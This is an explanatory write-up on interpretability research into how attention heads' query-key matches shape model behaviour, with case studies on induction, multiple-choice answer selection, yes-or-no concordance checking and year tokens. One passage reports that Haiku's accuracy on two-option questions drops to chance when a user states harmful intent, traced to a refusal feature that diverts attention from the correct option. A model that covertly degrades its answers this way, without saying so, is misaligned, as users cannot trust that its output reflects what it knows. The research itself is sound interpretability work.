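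In the other step, "Sally" picks up information about "Aunt". Most of the edges between the first "Aunt" and the first "Sally" connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong ones run through the same few heads. These heads mainly match "first name" features in the query with key features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

This differs from GPT-2 Small, where Ge and colleagues found that a previous-token head relied on position features. It also can't be the full explanation, because a feature that responds to titles in general doesn't distinguish the nearest title from the others. In a text with several titled names, "Sally" should attend to the title just before it. Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis. They describe their method for standard attention and expect it to extend to rotary position encoding.

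With a longer name, the heads behave more like textbook induction. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak, so the heads seem to make at least two independent matches and add the results. The query-side bias also interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues call this account "a dramatic oversimplification" because several other kinds of feature pairs also contribute. The list of pairs is complete, but an analyst still has to decide how many to examine.

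### Choosing an answer

The earlier graph for the question about the end of World War II explained how Haiku said "B" but not how it chose "B". Head loadings identified a fairly small group of heads for the relevant edges. In these heads' QK attributions, "correct answer" features on the key side interacted with the query-side bias and with query-side features that indicate a multiple-choice answer is needed. The heads therefore seem to favour correct answers at all times, and more strongly when the prompt requires a multiple-choice answer. This supports the hypothesis that Ameisen and colleagues couldn't test in March.

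Kamath and colleagues checked the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the key side of option B and adding them to option A or C. The model's answer changed with the steering. Each intervention covered all the tokens from the content of one option to the start of the next option's content, so it doesn't show exactly which token the heads depend on.

This circuit is incomplete, because the model must first recognise 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the year the war ended and from features for "end of World War 2" in the question. But error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, and the trace stopped there.

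In the November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used the same approach on a less familiar behaviour. Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce, so the model wasn't consistently choosing the wrong answer to withhold the right one.

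The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one in 93% of cases, but the answer-selecting heads no longer reliably attended to the correct option. The team traced this to a "refuse and redirect" feature in the query, which interacted negatively with "harm detection" features in the key. In a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature hardly interacted with "correct answer" features.

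Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the team suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. This is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention, which a graph with frozen attention patterns would not have shown. The role of the keys is less clear, because suppressing "harm detection" on the correct option didn't reliably help, but adding it to the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. Adding it may have lowered the incorrect option's attention score, leaving more attention for the correct one. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the team hadn't fully characterised, so the dictionary may not have captured all of the harm signal.

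A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that "correct answer" features can't be the main mechanism in general. If the options come before the question, the model can't compute which one is correct while processing them. Some Llama 3 models still do well on such prompts. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct scored 98.6% on a set of science questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In the three model-task combinations that the post examines, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders, which suggests a shared mechanism.

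The same heads could still be matching different features, as the post partly acknowledges. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that an answer-selecting head in Haiku does this. They used a tool, also called HeadVis, for studying one head across a wide range of text. None of the head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. In examples from sentiment classification and dialogue, the head matched a query for a kind of content to content of that kind that the model had marked as relevant, then copied it. The features were entirely different in each case.

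Many of these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues therefore lean towards a single general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced and have looked at only a handful of examples. When the options come first in the prompt, such a head might match the content of an option with a description of the wanted answer. Testing this would take more than a list of heads, but QK attributions on those prompts could do it.

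### Checking whether a banana is yellow

The most surprising case study concerns a yes-or-no question. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both got strong inputs from fairly general features on "banana", and differences between those inputs didn't explain why only one of the two was active. They differed in which heads carried the edges, and an ordinary attribution graph would have added the heads' contributions together.

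| | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" in the query, "banana" in the key | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| "Red" in the query, "banana" in the key | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| Feature the head helps activate | "Plausible properties" | "Discordant statements" |

In this circuit, the comparison happens in the QK match. The color token attends to "banana" through one group of heads if the two fit and through another group if they don't, and the OV circuits turn each result into a different signal. Freezing the attention patterns would therefore hide the step that determines the answer.

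To test this, the team suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one of these heads was also enough to change the answer. But changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it. This explanation fits the asymmetry, but they haven't identified the separate checks.

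The same heads respond to arithmetic. For "18+5=23", a feature at "23" for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with the "5" feature to raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores. Replacing 5 with 6 reverses both effects. Again, the team saw no clear sign that the model calculates the sum and then compares it with 23. It may instead check a property that the correct sum should have, just as a person can reject a sum because its last digit is wrong.

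The QK matrices also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary. Their eigenvalues, which partly describe how a head responds when the query and key contain the same direction, tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. It is unclear how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

The method also helped explain how Haiku handles the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit". A limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large", and their QK attributions involve "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. Suppressing the "opposite" features made Haiku predict "petit" itself or synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

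### From single examples to a rule

Each of these explanations starts from one prompt and doesn't always predict what a head will do on others. Luger and colleagues give an example from an early head. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. On individual examples, QK attributions pair a feature for the specific three digits with a feature for "1", which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried all these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit the feature pairs hadn't revealed.

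In another case, a head in Haiku attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a" with a weight of 0.87. The leading pair matched an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had put the Zambia feature on the "a" after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

Luger and colleagues had already found that this head attends to places that don't belong together. They wrote 185 test sentences, each listing four cities from a country and one from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any domestic one. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the original text reduced attention to the "a" to 0.08, which also fits this account. But with the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, well below the original 0.87. A mismatch between countries therefore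 explains some of the attention but probably not all of it. Many of the head's other examples didn't clearly fit the pattern either.

### Explaining a pattern rather than a score

QK attributions explain the score of one key token at a time, but the attention each token receives after the softmax depends on how all the scores compare. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule like "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. They have studied only individual pairs of tokens so far, so they would not have noticed such a rule.

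A list of pairs can therefore explain most of a token's attention score without explaining why the head prefers that token to another. Suppose two tokens score 10 and 9, so the head gives them 73% and 27% of its attention. If the leading pairs an analyst lists add up to 9 for each token, they explain 90% of the first score and all of the second, but a softmax over those sums would split the attention equally.

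Neither Kamath and colleagues nor the two later Anthropic studies report how much of an attention pattern their leading pairs can reproduce. Wynroe and Sharkey rebuilt whole patterns in 2024, but with features trained for that purpose. Lee and colleagues measure how much their directions leave unexplained in the attention scores, but not in the patterns. The parameter-based method of Bushnaq and colleagues lets an analyst select pairs and see their joint contribution to the scores across a whole prompt. This makes competing tokens easier to compare, though the method still measures scores rather than patterns.

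ACC++, the method of Franco and colleagues, comes closer to explaining attention itself because it tests signals by their effect on the attention weight. These tests show that attention to the token depended on the selected signals and on competition from other tokens, but they don't measure how much of the attention pattern the signals explain.

The method also adds detail to the circuit for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Gemma-2 2B, this circuit includes a head that matches "state" with "containing" and another that matches "containing" with "Dallas". The March 2025 graph of Haiku could not represent such matches.

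### Open-source versions

After Kamath and colleagues published their method, researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote on Neuronpedia that nobody had yet reproduced it on open-source models. They also listed identifying important suppressive edges as an open problem and said that error nodes often prevented them from tracing important circuits.

On April 21, 2026, Lin and colleagues announced an open alternative, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which is the viewer for OpenMOSS's graphs with Lorsa units. It is a related method rather than a replication because it doesn't explain the model's original heads.

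In May 2026, Luger and colleagues released the interface of *HeadVis*, with a demonstration covering every head in Google's Gemma 3 1B. Users have to build their own server to calculate new QK attributions. The release also omits the tools for entering new text and for ranking heads by their attention between two tokens, both of which the team used in its own case studies.

Freezing attention patterns has remained common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the circuit-tracer library and treats attention patterns as constants. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes circuit tracing with cross-layer transcoders as holding attention patterns fixed.
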